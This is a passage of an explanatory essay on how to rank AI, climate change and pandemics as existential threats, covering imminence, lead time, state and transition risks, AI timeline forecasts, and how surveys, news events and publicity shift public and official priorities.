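Not knowing the remedy is a reason to start research early, because nobody knows how long finding one will take. It is a weaker reason to put AI ahead of climate change in general. A known remedy protects nobody if governments won't adopt it, and money spent on a known remedy is more likely to achieve something than money spent looking for an unknown one. "Eventually" also means after a long delay here, because carbon dioxide leaves the air so slowly.

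Hinton's later remarks are more clearly about timing. He told CBS that AI had developed faster than he expected and that human-level AI could arrive in ten years or less, according to Fortune. Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide* reports his view that the US Congress may have only about a year to adopt safety measures. In November 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reported that Hinton saw a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity. He also thought AI systems were close to developing their own successors without human help.

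He seems to have changed his mind about the response as well. In 2023 he called a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems "utterly unrealistic". By November 2026 Kennedy placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI down. That is consistent with his reason for worrying, because if the threat is close and nobody knows the remedy, delaying it is one of the few useful things people can do.

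### A nearer threat can be the smaller one

How soon a threat could strike doesn't determine how likely it is to end humanity. Suppose one hypothetical threat is a single event next year with a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity, after which the danger is over, and another has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity every year. The chance of surviving the second for a century is 0.999^100, or about 90.5 per cent, so its cumulative risk is about 9.5 per cent. That risk first exceeds the single event's 5 per cent in the fifty-second year.

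If a government could remove only one of these threats, it should remove the yearly risk, even though the single event is 50 times as dangerous next year. But if it could remove either threat with a year's work and then move on to the other, it should deal with the single event first. Humanity would then face the yearly risk of 0.1 per cent for one more year, whereas the reverse order would leave it exposed to the full 5 per cent.

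The example therefore counts against using imminence to decide which threat is greater or deserves more effort in total, but not against using it to decide which to work on first, provided the government turns to the second threat afterwards, which governments often fail to do. If a new 5 per cent danger appeared every year, a government that always dealt with the nearest threat would never get to the yearly risk.

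How near a threat is also depends on which harms count. Heat and floods made worse by climate change are killing people now, so climate change is the most imminent of the three (or has already arrived) if any serious harm counts, but probably the most distant if only extinction does. People who say that AI is nearer than climate change are usually comparing the possible end of humanity from AI with the worst of the warming.

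### Lead time

When setting priorities, the date a threat will arrive is less useful than the latest date people can start work to prevent it. If one harm is 40 years away and takes 45 years to prevent, work on it needed to start five years ago. If another is 10 years away and takes six years to prevent, work on it could start as late as four years from now.

| | Distant harm | Near harm |
|---|---|---|
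| Years until it strikes | 40 | 10 |
| Years needed to prevent it | 45 | 6 |
| Years to spare | −5 | 4 |

Work on the distant harm should have started five years ago, while work on the near one could start four years from now and still finish in time. If different people can do the two jobs, those working on the distant harm need to start today. Anyone who waits until the distant harm is the nearest threat left will have about 30 years for a 45-year job.

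The choice is harder if the same people must do both jobs in turn. If they start with the near harm, they will finish work on the distant one in year 51, so people will suffer the distant harm for 11 years instead of five. If they start with the distant harm, the near one will strike in full in year 10. They should probably start with the near harm if it could end humanity and the distant one would build up gradually. If the distant harm could end humanity and the near one would build up gradually, six extra years of exposure to the distant harm might be worse.

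Climate change resembles the distant harm in this example. A power station built today may run for decades, and its carbon dioxide will keep warming the planet long after the station closes. Late action still helps, though, because each tonne of emissions avoided slightly reduces the eventual warming.

For AI, the time needed is as uncertain as the time available. Laws, treaties and safety research may take many years, and, as in Ord's skyscraper example, hiring more people can't always speed up work that has to happen in order. If making AI safe takes 20 years and dangerous AI is ten years away, that work is further behind schedule than the 45-year job.

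### Nobody knows the dates

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people still differ by decades. The forecasters below describe slightly different events, so the dates aren't exactly comparable.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Not given |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, as Ord reported in March 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks | Median 2030 | 80 per cent range from 2027 to after 2050 |
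| Ord, March 2026 | AI could take over if it had the wrong goals | Median 2038 | 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years away |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | 20 per cent chance of an "intelligence explosion" before 2029 |

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself so quickly that it soon surpasses every human expert. Patel, a podcaster, announced the 2030 forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, and cited rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change. Erdil, an AI researcher, gave the later date two weeks afterwards in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

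The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In November 2026, its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks, and had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year, to nearly seven working weeks. This is good evidence for taking early dates seriously, but it doesn't establish when, or whether, AI would become able to escape human control.

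Forecasters who seem to disagree can also have much in common. Kokotajlo is known for predicting that AI will arrive very soon, but he gives a 28 per cent chance of this happening in the current US presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after and 24 per cent later still. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong. Ord thinks nearly everyone should consider a similarly wide range of dates.

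Ord warns politicians against picking whichever date suits them. If experts give a volcano a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, a mayor can't ignore the risk just because an eruption is unlikely. Waiting for the experts to agree would be no better, since they may not agree until AI has transformed the world. In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin in July 2026, Ord still gave 2038 as his median but said he couldn't rule out the next nine months.

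Uncertainty is also a reason not to give up on slow projects. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, and that AI has about a 1 in 5 chance of transforming the world within that time. The book therefore keeps 80 per cent of the value it would have had with no deadline. If it would have done twice as much good as the best quick project, it is still worth 1.6 times as much. But Ord adds that direct work on AI safety is more valuable now because few people are doing it, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance that a slow project will finish too late.

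A natural pandemic or an attack with an engineered disease could start tomorrow or not for 50 years. If "nearest" means the earliest date on which a threat could strike, however small the chance, pandemics come first every year. They can't be ranked by their most likely date because they don't have one.

### Risks that last and risks of a single transition

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom drew a distinction that explains why it makes sense to put a date on some threats but not others. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) calls the two kinds state risks and step (or transition) risks. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, so it builds up for as long as the condition lasts. Asteroids are an example, and so is nuclear war while countries keep nuclear weapons. A transition risk comes from passing through one dangerous change, such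 as the creation of the first superintelligence. It rises sharply at that moment and then largely stops growing, because the change has either ended in catastrophe or gone well.

Delay in reducing a state risk does harm, but it seldom removes most of the benefit. If people halve the 0.1 per cent yearly risk from the earlier example at once, the total over a century falls from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent. If they halve it ten years from now, the total is about 5.4 per cent. With a transition risk, safety work that arrives ten years after the transition may be useless. How soon a threat will arrive is therefore a much better guide to priority for transition risks than for state risks.

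People can also choose when to go through some transitions. Unlike an asteroid impact, the arrival of AI depends on when companies build it. McAleese examines whether postponing superintelligence would lower the total risk. A delay would give researchers longer to make it safe, but humanity would remain exposed to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might have removed.

McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes at 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 0.0001 percentage points a year. If natural risks were the only other dangers, a year's delay would remove 10,000 times as much risk as it added.

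Including human-made dangers makes the comparison closer. By Ord's estimates, the risks other than AI add up to roughly 7 per cent over a century, or 0.07 percentage points a year if spread evenly. If a year of research lowers the risk from AI by one point, as McAleese estimates, a year's delay would still remove about 14 times as much risk as it adds. But if the research lowered it by only 0.05 points, delay would slightly increase the total risk. The answer depends mostly on how much researchers would achieve with the extra time, and McAleese admits that the estimate is very uncertain.

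None of the Big Three is purely a state risk or purely a transition risk. Natural pandemics are the clearest state risk. Engineered pathogens become a state risk once enough people can make them, and remain one until defences catch up. Warming builds up over time like a state risk, but crossing a threshold beyond which it feeds on itself would be a transition. AI may not be a single transition if the lasting danger comes from many people being able to misuse powerful systems.

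### When one threat changes another

The order can also depend on how the near threat would affect the later ones. Suppose a transition to powerful AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity, and the other threats, which all come afterwards, have an 8 per cent chance between them. A government can cut either risk by a fifth. The table uses these invented numbers to show the reduction in total risk, in percentage points.

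| If AI arrives safely, the later risk | Gain from cutting the AI risk | Gain from cutting the later risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 8 per cent | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| Falls to 2 per cent, because AI helps with defence | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Rises to 16 per cent, because AI helps attackers | 0.84 | 3.04 |

The near threat should come first only in the middle case, in which surviving it makes the future much safer. The gain from working on AI is nearly the same in all three cases, but the danger that remains afterwards differs, and this changes how much good the later work can do.

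People who expect AI to cure diseases and clean up the atmosphere are thinking of something like the middle case, while people who worry about AI-designed viruses are thinking of the last one. Both groups could be partly right, and then the order would depend on which effect is larger.

### Combining imminence with the rest

People who defend imminence as a criterion can accept most of these objections. They need only claim that it is one factor in ranking threats, along with probability, severity and tractability (how much a given effort would reduce the danger). Those other three determine how much good the work would do, while imminence and lead time determine how much of that good people would lose by doing something else first.

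Suppose a near threat has a 2 per cent chance of ending humanity in five years, and a five-year programme would remove a tenth of that risk, or 0.2 percentage points. A distant threat has a 6 per cent chance of ending humanity in 30 years, and a programme of the same length and cost would remove a fifth of that, or 1.2 points. The government can run only one programme at a time.

If the distant programme would work just as well five years later, the government should start with the near threat. That would remove 1.4 points in total, against 1.2 if it started with the distant threat and missed the chance to deal with the near one. But if the distant programme would remove only 0.9 points when started late, starting with the near threat would remove 1.1 points in total, and starting with the distant one would remove 1.2. The near threat should come first only if delaying work on it would lose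 more benefit than delaying work on the distant one.

Severity can change the order too. Suppose a near threat has a 50 per cent chance of killing 100 million people, and a distant one has a 0.5 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion. The expected deaths are 50 million and 40 million, so someone who counts only those deaths would put the near threat slightly ahead. But anyone who agrees with Parfit about the importance of later generations would put the distant threat far ahead, unless there was plenty of time to deal with it after the near one.

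This way of ranking gives an early start to different kinds of work on the Big Three. Safety research and rules for AI should come early because the transition might be close, the remedy is uncertain and there may be no second chance. Cutting emissions should also come early because it takes decades. Watching for new diseases has no target date, so health services have to do it every year. A government that can pay for all three has little reason to make two of them wait, since epidemiologists and wind farm engineers can't easily switch to AI research. Imminence matters most for resources that could go to any of the three, such as uncommitted money, senior ministers' time and the careers of people who have not yet chosen a field.

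## How events and publicity change which threat comes first

Which threat a public, a group of experts or a government puts first depends partly on the news. Few people decide by weighing probability, severity and lead time. Surveys that repeat the same question show how much these priorities change, and studies of the COVID-19 pandemic help to explain why.

### What repeated surveys show

The French insurer AXA and the polling company Ipsos run an annual survey that covers the Big Three. People choose five risks from a list according to their potential impact over the next five to ten years (AXA, *Future Risks Report*, 2025). A first choice earns five points, a second choice four, and so on. The table shows the rankings by AXA's panel of experts, with the general public's ranking of AI in the last column.

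| Year | Climate change | Pandemics | AI (from 2022) | AI, general public (from 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1st | 8th | – | – |
| 2020, during COVID-19 | 2nd | 1st | – | – |
| 2022 | 1st | 5th | 14th | 19th |
| 2023, after the release of ChatGPT | 1st | 9th | 4th | 11th |
| 2024 | 1st | 9th | 4th | 10th |
| 2025 | 1st | Below 10th | 4th | 7th |
| 2026 | 2nd | Below 5th | 1st | 2nd |

COVID-19 greatly increased experts' concern about pandemics, but the effect didn't last. Atlas Magazine's *Ranking of emerging risks in 2020* reports that the share of experts who named pandemics rose from 23 per cent in 2019 to 56 per cent a year later. AXA (2020) reported that climate change stayed first in Europe but fell to third in Asia and America. Five years later, pandemics had dropped out of the experts' global top ten, although Europe was the only region where they had left the regional top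 ten.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two months it had more than 100 million users, according to L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années?* (2026). The experts moved AI up ten places to fourth in the next survey, kept it there for three years, and then ranked it first. The public ranked AI lower at first and raised it more gradually, but AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026) found that every generation still ranked climate change first.

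The last step is less certain than it looks, because in 2026 AXA changed the panel and cut the list of risks from 25 to 20. The 2025 list had separate entries for "ethical risks regarding the use of technology" and "risks related to smart and autonomous systems". If a shorter list leaves out entries like these, some people who would have chosen them will choose AI instead, and AI will rise in the ranking without anyone becoming more worried about it. The public survey also covers a different set of countries than before.

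AXA also uses the word "experts" loosely. In 2026, 89 per cent of them worked for AXA and the rest came from its professional networks. The year before, AXA had counted all staff who answered as experts, whatever their specialism. They know a lot about risk in general, but few of them can be authorities on viruses or machine learning.

The date of a survey also matters. People answered the 2026 questions between 14 May and 24 June, during heatwaves in western Europe, fears about Ebola and hantavirus, and tensions in the Middle East that had pushed up energy prices. Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026) reports AXA's warning that these events may have affected the answers. The survey came before that summer's fires and droughts and before the warnings about AI that filled the news in September. AXA published the results in October, so a reader could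 easily mistake them for a reaction to those warnings.

AXA's question isn't about extinction either. People who chose AI as a main risk most often cited its effect on human rights, along with bias and the misuse of data. The next most common reason was jobs. Someone can put AI first for those reasons and still think it has no chance of ending humanity.

The polling company YouGov asks Britons which causes from a list are most likely to make humans extinct, and lets them choose up to three.

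| Cause | 2016 | January 2022, after nearly two years of COVID-19 | After Russia invaded Ukraine, 2022 | 2023, after the release of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 61% | 55% |
| Climate change | 31% | 42% | 41% | 38% |
| A pandemic | 27% | 30% | About 30% | 29% |
| Robots or AI | 5% | About 7% | 7% | 17% |

COVID-19 disrupted nearly everybody's life, but the share of people citing a pandemic as a threat rose only from 27 to 30 per cent, which was within the margin of error. The war in Ukraine raised the share citing nuclear war by 18 points within weeks. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) found that AI was the only threat whose share grew over the next 15 months, but it was still far behind the other three.

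YouGov also asked which dangers the government should have contingency plans for, and COVID-19 did affect those answers. Support for pandemic plans rose by 11 points between 2016 and January 2022, to 84 per cent. The public seems to have decided that pandemics are worth preparing for, but not that one is likely to kill everybody. Support for planning against robots and AI rose from 27 per cent in 2016 to 43 per cent in 2022 and 64 per cent in 2023, so it was climbing well before ChatGPT was released.

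Small differences in the wording or format of a survey question can change the order of threats as much as a war does. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked Britons to name the three likeliest causes of extinction in the next 100 years without showing them a list. Climate change came first with 58 per cent, followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction with 42, pandemics with 37 and AI with 9. A year earlier, when YouGov gave respondents a list, nuclear war was well ahead of climate change. The surveys also differ in date and in the period they asked about, so the missing list may not fully explain the different order, but the difference isn't good evidence of a swing in public opinion.

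The time horizon has an even larger effect. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks 33 risks based on a survey of people in business, government, universities and other organisations. "Adverse outcomes of AI" ranked 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. The same people gave both answers, so a newspaper could report either that leaders hardly worry about AI or that they worry about it a great deal. Extreme weather ranked first over ten years for the third year running, but Down To Earth's *Extreme weather events world’s most severe long-term risk* (2026) notes that it had fallen to fourth in the two-year ranking.

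### The finite pool of worry

A popular explanation for these shifts is the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that when people become more worried about one threat, they become less worried about others. Researchers first used it to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. They found some support for it after the 2008 recession, when people expressed more doubt that climate change was real or serious.

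Rankings can't test this hypothesis, because when AI moves up to first place, another threat has to move down, even if everyone is more worried about every threat. L'ADN reports that Brice Teinturier of Ipsos made this point about the 2026 results, saying that climate change's fall to second place doesn't mean it has stopped worrying people.

Limiting people to three choices can have a similar effect. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 Americans, 12 per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans chose AI as a likely cause of extinction. But Democrats were more likely to choose climate change (56 per cent, against 12 per cent of Republicans) and a pandemic (35 per cent, against 19 per cent), so some may have had no choice left for AI.

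The Ukraine result is more informative because YouGov found that every other cause stayed about where it was when nuclear war gained 18 points. If worry about one threat always displaced worry about another, fewer people should have chosen climate change or pandemics. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, since people who had chosen one or two causes in January could add nuclear war without dropping anything, and YouGov asked about likelihood rather than worry.

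COVID-19 provided a better test because it was sudden, frightening and hard to ignore. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) compared the answers 1,858 UK residents gave in April 2019 with the answers the same people gave in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. Earlier studies had surveyed different people each time, so a change could have come from the sample rather than from people changing their answers.

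Hardly anyone did. Answers to three of the survey's four questions about how serious climate change was didn't change significantly. On the fourth, about its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Answers to four of the five statements about whether climate change was real and caused by people moved slightly towards accepting that it was. After the 2008 recession, opinion had moved away from accepting this.

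Evensen and his colleagues also asked directly which was the bigger threat to the future.

| Bigger threat to the future of | COVID-19 | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| The UK | 43% | 42% |
| Europe | 40% | 45% |
| The world | 33% | 55% |

The people who gave these answers were still living under fairly strict rules because of the virus. They seem to have separated what was disrupting their own lives from what would do the most harm in the long run.

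The study has limitations. A third of the people in the first survey didn't take the second. The surveys were also fourteen months apart, so concern could have dipped in March 2020 and recovered by June. Other events between the surveys, including school strikes for the climate and huge wildfires in Australia, might have raised concern about as much as COVID-19 lowered it. The researchers doubted this, partly because people who had heard about those events were no more likely to have changed their minds about how serious climate change was. Their preferred explanation is that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry.

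### The finite pool of attention

A rival hypothesis is that people have a limited pool of attention rather than worry. On this view, a person who spends the evening reading about hospital admissions has less time to read about melting ice but, if asked, would still say they were just as worried about it.

Both hypotheses predict that attention to climate change should fall during the pandemic, but they differ about worry. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tested both in the United States, Italy and China, using surveys of people's attention to various threats and worry about them, and measures of how often the threats appeared on Twitter and in the news. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Data from a large group of Americans followed over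 time confirmed this.

Worry about the two threats even tended to rise together. One possible reason is that people saw the threats as connected, for example because damage to nature contributes to both, but this didn't fully explain the pattern. Another is that being anxious about a virus makes the rest of the world seem more threatening too. Psychologists call this affect generalisation, and it predicts the opposite of a finite pool of worry.

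Evensen and colleagues found the same fall in attention in about 124 million tweets sent from the UK between March 2019 and August 2020. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 per cent before March 2020 to 0.064 per cent from March to August 2020. In those later months, "covid" was over 20 times as common as "climate".

### Why tweets and surveys disagree

Two studies from Stony Brook University in New York give the finite pool of worry more support. In 2022 Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh found that when there were more COVID-19 cases and deaths, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. The drop in tweets could reflect a limit on either worry or attention, but the drop in fear is harder to explain if only attention is limited.

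The later study, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), measured emotion in nearly 24 million climate tweets from 2018 to 2022 using three lexicons, which are lists that link words to feelings. Climate tweets contained less fear, anxiety and other negative emotion when COVID-19 was surging, even after the researchers accounted for hurricanes, wildfires, press coverage of climate change, and political events such as the 2020 presidential election. The relationship was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years, as one would expect if people were getting used to the pandemic.

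The surveys and the tweets can both be right, because they measure different things. Survey researchers ask everyone in their sample about climate change, including people who haven't thought about it for weeks, and the question directs their attention to it. People tweet about climate change only if they are already thinking about it and want to post.

The people who post can therefore change even if nobody's feelings do. In an invented example, 100 people tweet about climate change on an ordinary day, 40 of them fearfully. During a surge of COVID-19, 20 of the fearful ones and 10 of the others tweet about the virus instead. That leaves 70 climate tweets, 20 of them fearful, so the fearful share drops from 40 to 29 per cent although everyone is as worried about the climate as before. The most anxious people might well be the first to switch, since they're likely to be anxious about the virus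 too.

The surveys have a limitation too, because Evensen and his colleagues asked mostly about beliefs, such as whether climate change is real and how serious it is. A person can hold such a belief for years while dread comes and goes. Daily tweets might show a week of less dread, which two surveys 14 months apart would probably miss. Sisco and colleagues did ask about worry itself, though, and found no decline.

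Overall, the evidence favours a finite pool of attention over a finite pool of worry. The surveys come closer than the tweets to measuring what people think, and the people who wrote the tweets aren't typical of the public. But the Stony Brook results are a good reason not to dismiss the finite pool of worry altogether, at least for short periods when a new threat is most frightening.

### Whether talk of AI doom hides present harms

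The same argument occurs in debates about AI, where some critics say that warnings about extinction distract the public from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs. If people's capacity for worry is finite, the warnings should have that effect.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with about 10,800 people in total, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or described its benefits. They then measured how concerned participants were about various dangers.

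The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about present harms. Participants were much more worried about present harms in any case. The experiment gives stronger evidence about cause and effect than the COVID-19 studies because the researchers decided who saw which headlines, so other events in the world could not explain the difference between the groups.

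However, reading a few headlines in an online survey is very different from seeing a subject dominate the news for months. The experiments also measured concern, which is probably less scarce than space on a front page or time in a parliamentary committee. A committee that spends its spring on superintelligence can't spend the same weeks on biased hiring software. Warnings about extinction could therefore crowd out other subjects in the news and in parliament without changing the public's worries.

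### Worry without priority

People can also worry about a threat but give it almost no priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of those polled thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

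By subtraction, about 2 per cent of voters both thought extinction from AI was likely and put AI in their top two. That is roughly 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else, and rounding could explain the whole gap. Expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to whether voters treated it as a leading issue.

That can be rational. A voter may think no politician can do anything about AI, or may be unable to pay the rent this month. "Likely" also doesn't specify when, and an extinction in 500 years is a poor guide to voting in November. But the result means a poll about fear is a bad way to find out what people want their government to do first.

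The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a potential AI threat to human survival. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and another 46 per cent saw a significant or moderate risk. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) points out that the pollsters asked these questions between 13 and 15 September 2026, when current and former Anthropic employees were making headlines by warning that AI could kill everyone. Without answers to the same questions from a quieter month, the polls cannot show how much of the fear came from those headlines.

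Publicity doesn't affect everybody equally. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress, so the difference must come largely from which reports they saw, whom they trusted, or what their own side was saying.

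### Officials in 2026

Governments can change their priorities even faster than the public. President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. On 4 October, 20 days later, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner.

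The politics of AI had changed in 20 days, though AI itself can't have changed much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI had agreed that it was time to pace it. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed banning superintelligence, but Trump rejected the ban because he wanted America to lead the race. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent of Americans supported a pause, including 44 per cent of those on the right.

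The public record supports only the claim that AI moved up Trump's agenda in less than three weeks, at a time of intense publicity and with no obvious new evidence about the danger. The task force does not prove that he changed his mind about extinction, because a president can think such fears are nonsense and still want somebody to deal with cyberattacks, foreign spies or Chinese competition. But he may have learned something in private that changed his view.

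In 2023, after the Center for AI Safety published a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said he wanted people to be "reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this". His government presumably already had access to most of the signatories' arguments, but the publicity around the statement made it harder to say nothing.

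Threats can move down an official agenda in the same way. Down To Earth reports that Trump withdrew the United States from the UN's climate convention and several other organisations that work on climate action. The scientific evidence for warming hadn't weakened. Guterres dropped disease from his list of existential threats between 2021 and 2026, although nobody had shown that zoonotic viruses were less dangerous.

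Limited attention probably matters more for officials than for the public. People can easily worry about many things at once, but a president has limited time for briefings, and a task force needs staff who would otherwise be working on something else.

### When a change of priority is reasonable

People still have a good reason to move a threat up their ranking if they learn that it is likelier, worse or easier to prevent than they thought, but not if they have only seen more frightening pictures of it. These are hard to separate in practice because big events usually supply both the information and the pictures.

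One way to separate them is to ask how much more likely the event was if the threat is large than if it is small. Suppose that before 2020 someone thought the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 was either 2 per cent or 0.5 per cent, and considered the two equally likely. The chance of at least one in a decade is about 18 per cent in the first case and 5 per cent in the second. After one such pandemic in ten years, they should be about 79 per cent confident in the higher figure. Their best estimate of the yearly chance then rises from 1.25 to about 1.7 per cent.

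That change could easily justify a bigger budget for vaccines, but it's much too small to justify moving natural pandemics to the top of a list of extinction threats. If Ord's estimate for them, 1 in 10,000 over a century, rose in the same proportion, it would become about 1 in 7,400, still well below his 1 in 1,000 for climate change.

The British public responded in roughly this way. Support for pandemic planning rose considerably, while the share who expected a pandemic to end humanity hardly changed. AXA's experts are harder to judge. It made sense to rank pandemics first in 2020, because the question covered the next five to ten years and a pandemic was under way. Some of the later fall made sense too, because vaccines had arrived quickly and other dangers had grown. But the 2020 pandemic was nearly as strong evidence in 2025 of how often pandemics happen as it was at the time. If the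 experts dropped pandemics from the top ten mainly because news coverage had faded, that part of the fall was a mistake.

When Russia invaded Ukraine, a state with thousands of nuclear weapons started a major war in Europe, and its president's threats renewed questions about whether it would use them. Anybody estimating the chance of a nuclear war that year should have raised their estimate. People were also watching burning apartment blocks on television every night. The 18-point rise may have been about right or far too large, and the survey results don't show which, because respondents named likely causes rather than estimating probabilities.

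ChatGPT is a harder case, because whether it counted as evidence depended on what a person already knew. Researchers who had used earlier language models already knew most of what it could do, but a risk manager at an insurance company may have had no idea that a computer could write a passable report. The later results in mathematics and software gave specialists a reason to revise their estimates too. People who raise their estimate because they've learned what AI can do are responding to evidence, even if others already knew it.

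Warnings from experts are also evidence. When AI researchers who had been silent say their work might kill everyone, a listener learns something about what informed people think. Reading the same warning in ten newspapers adds no further evidence, though it may feel like ten warnings. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many equally well-informed people disagree.

A lack of publicity can mislead people just as easily. A laboratory accident that officials keep quiet, or another year of rising carbon dioxide, may be better evidence of danger than any front-page story. People who wait for a vivid event before changing their minds will be late to recognize every threat that doesn't produce one, and for some threats the first vivid event might be the catastrophe itself.

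One good reason to act on a vivid event, even when it provides no new evidence, is that a government can often pass a law or find money only while the public is paying attention. The threat is no bigger than before, but it is easier to do something about, so campaigners are right to have their plans ready. It is sensible to spend the money on things that will keep working after attention has moved on, such as a permanent network of laboratories that look for new viruses, rather than on a temporary task force, which is more likely to be disbanded when news coverage fades.
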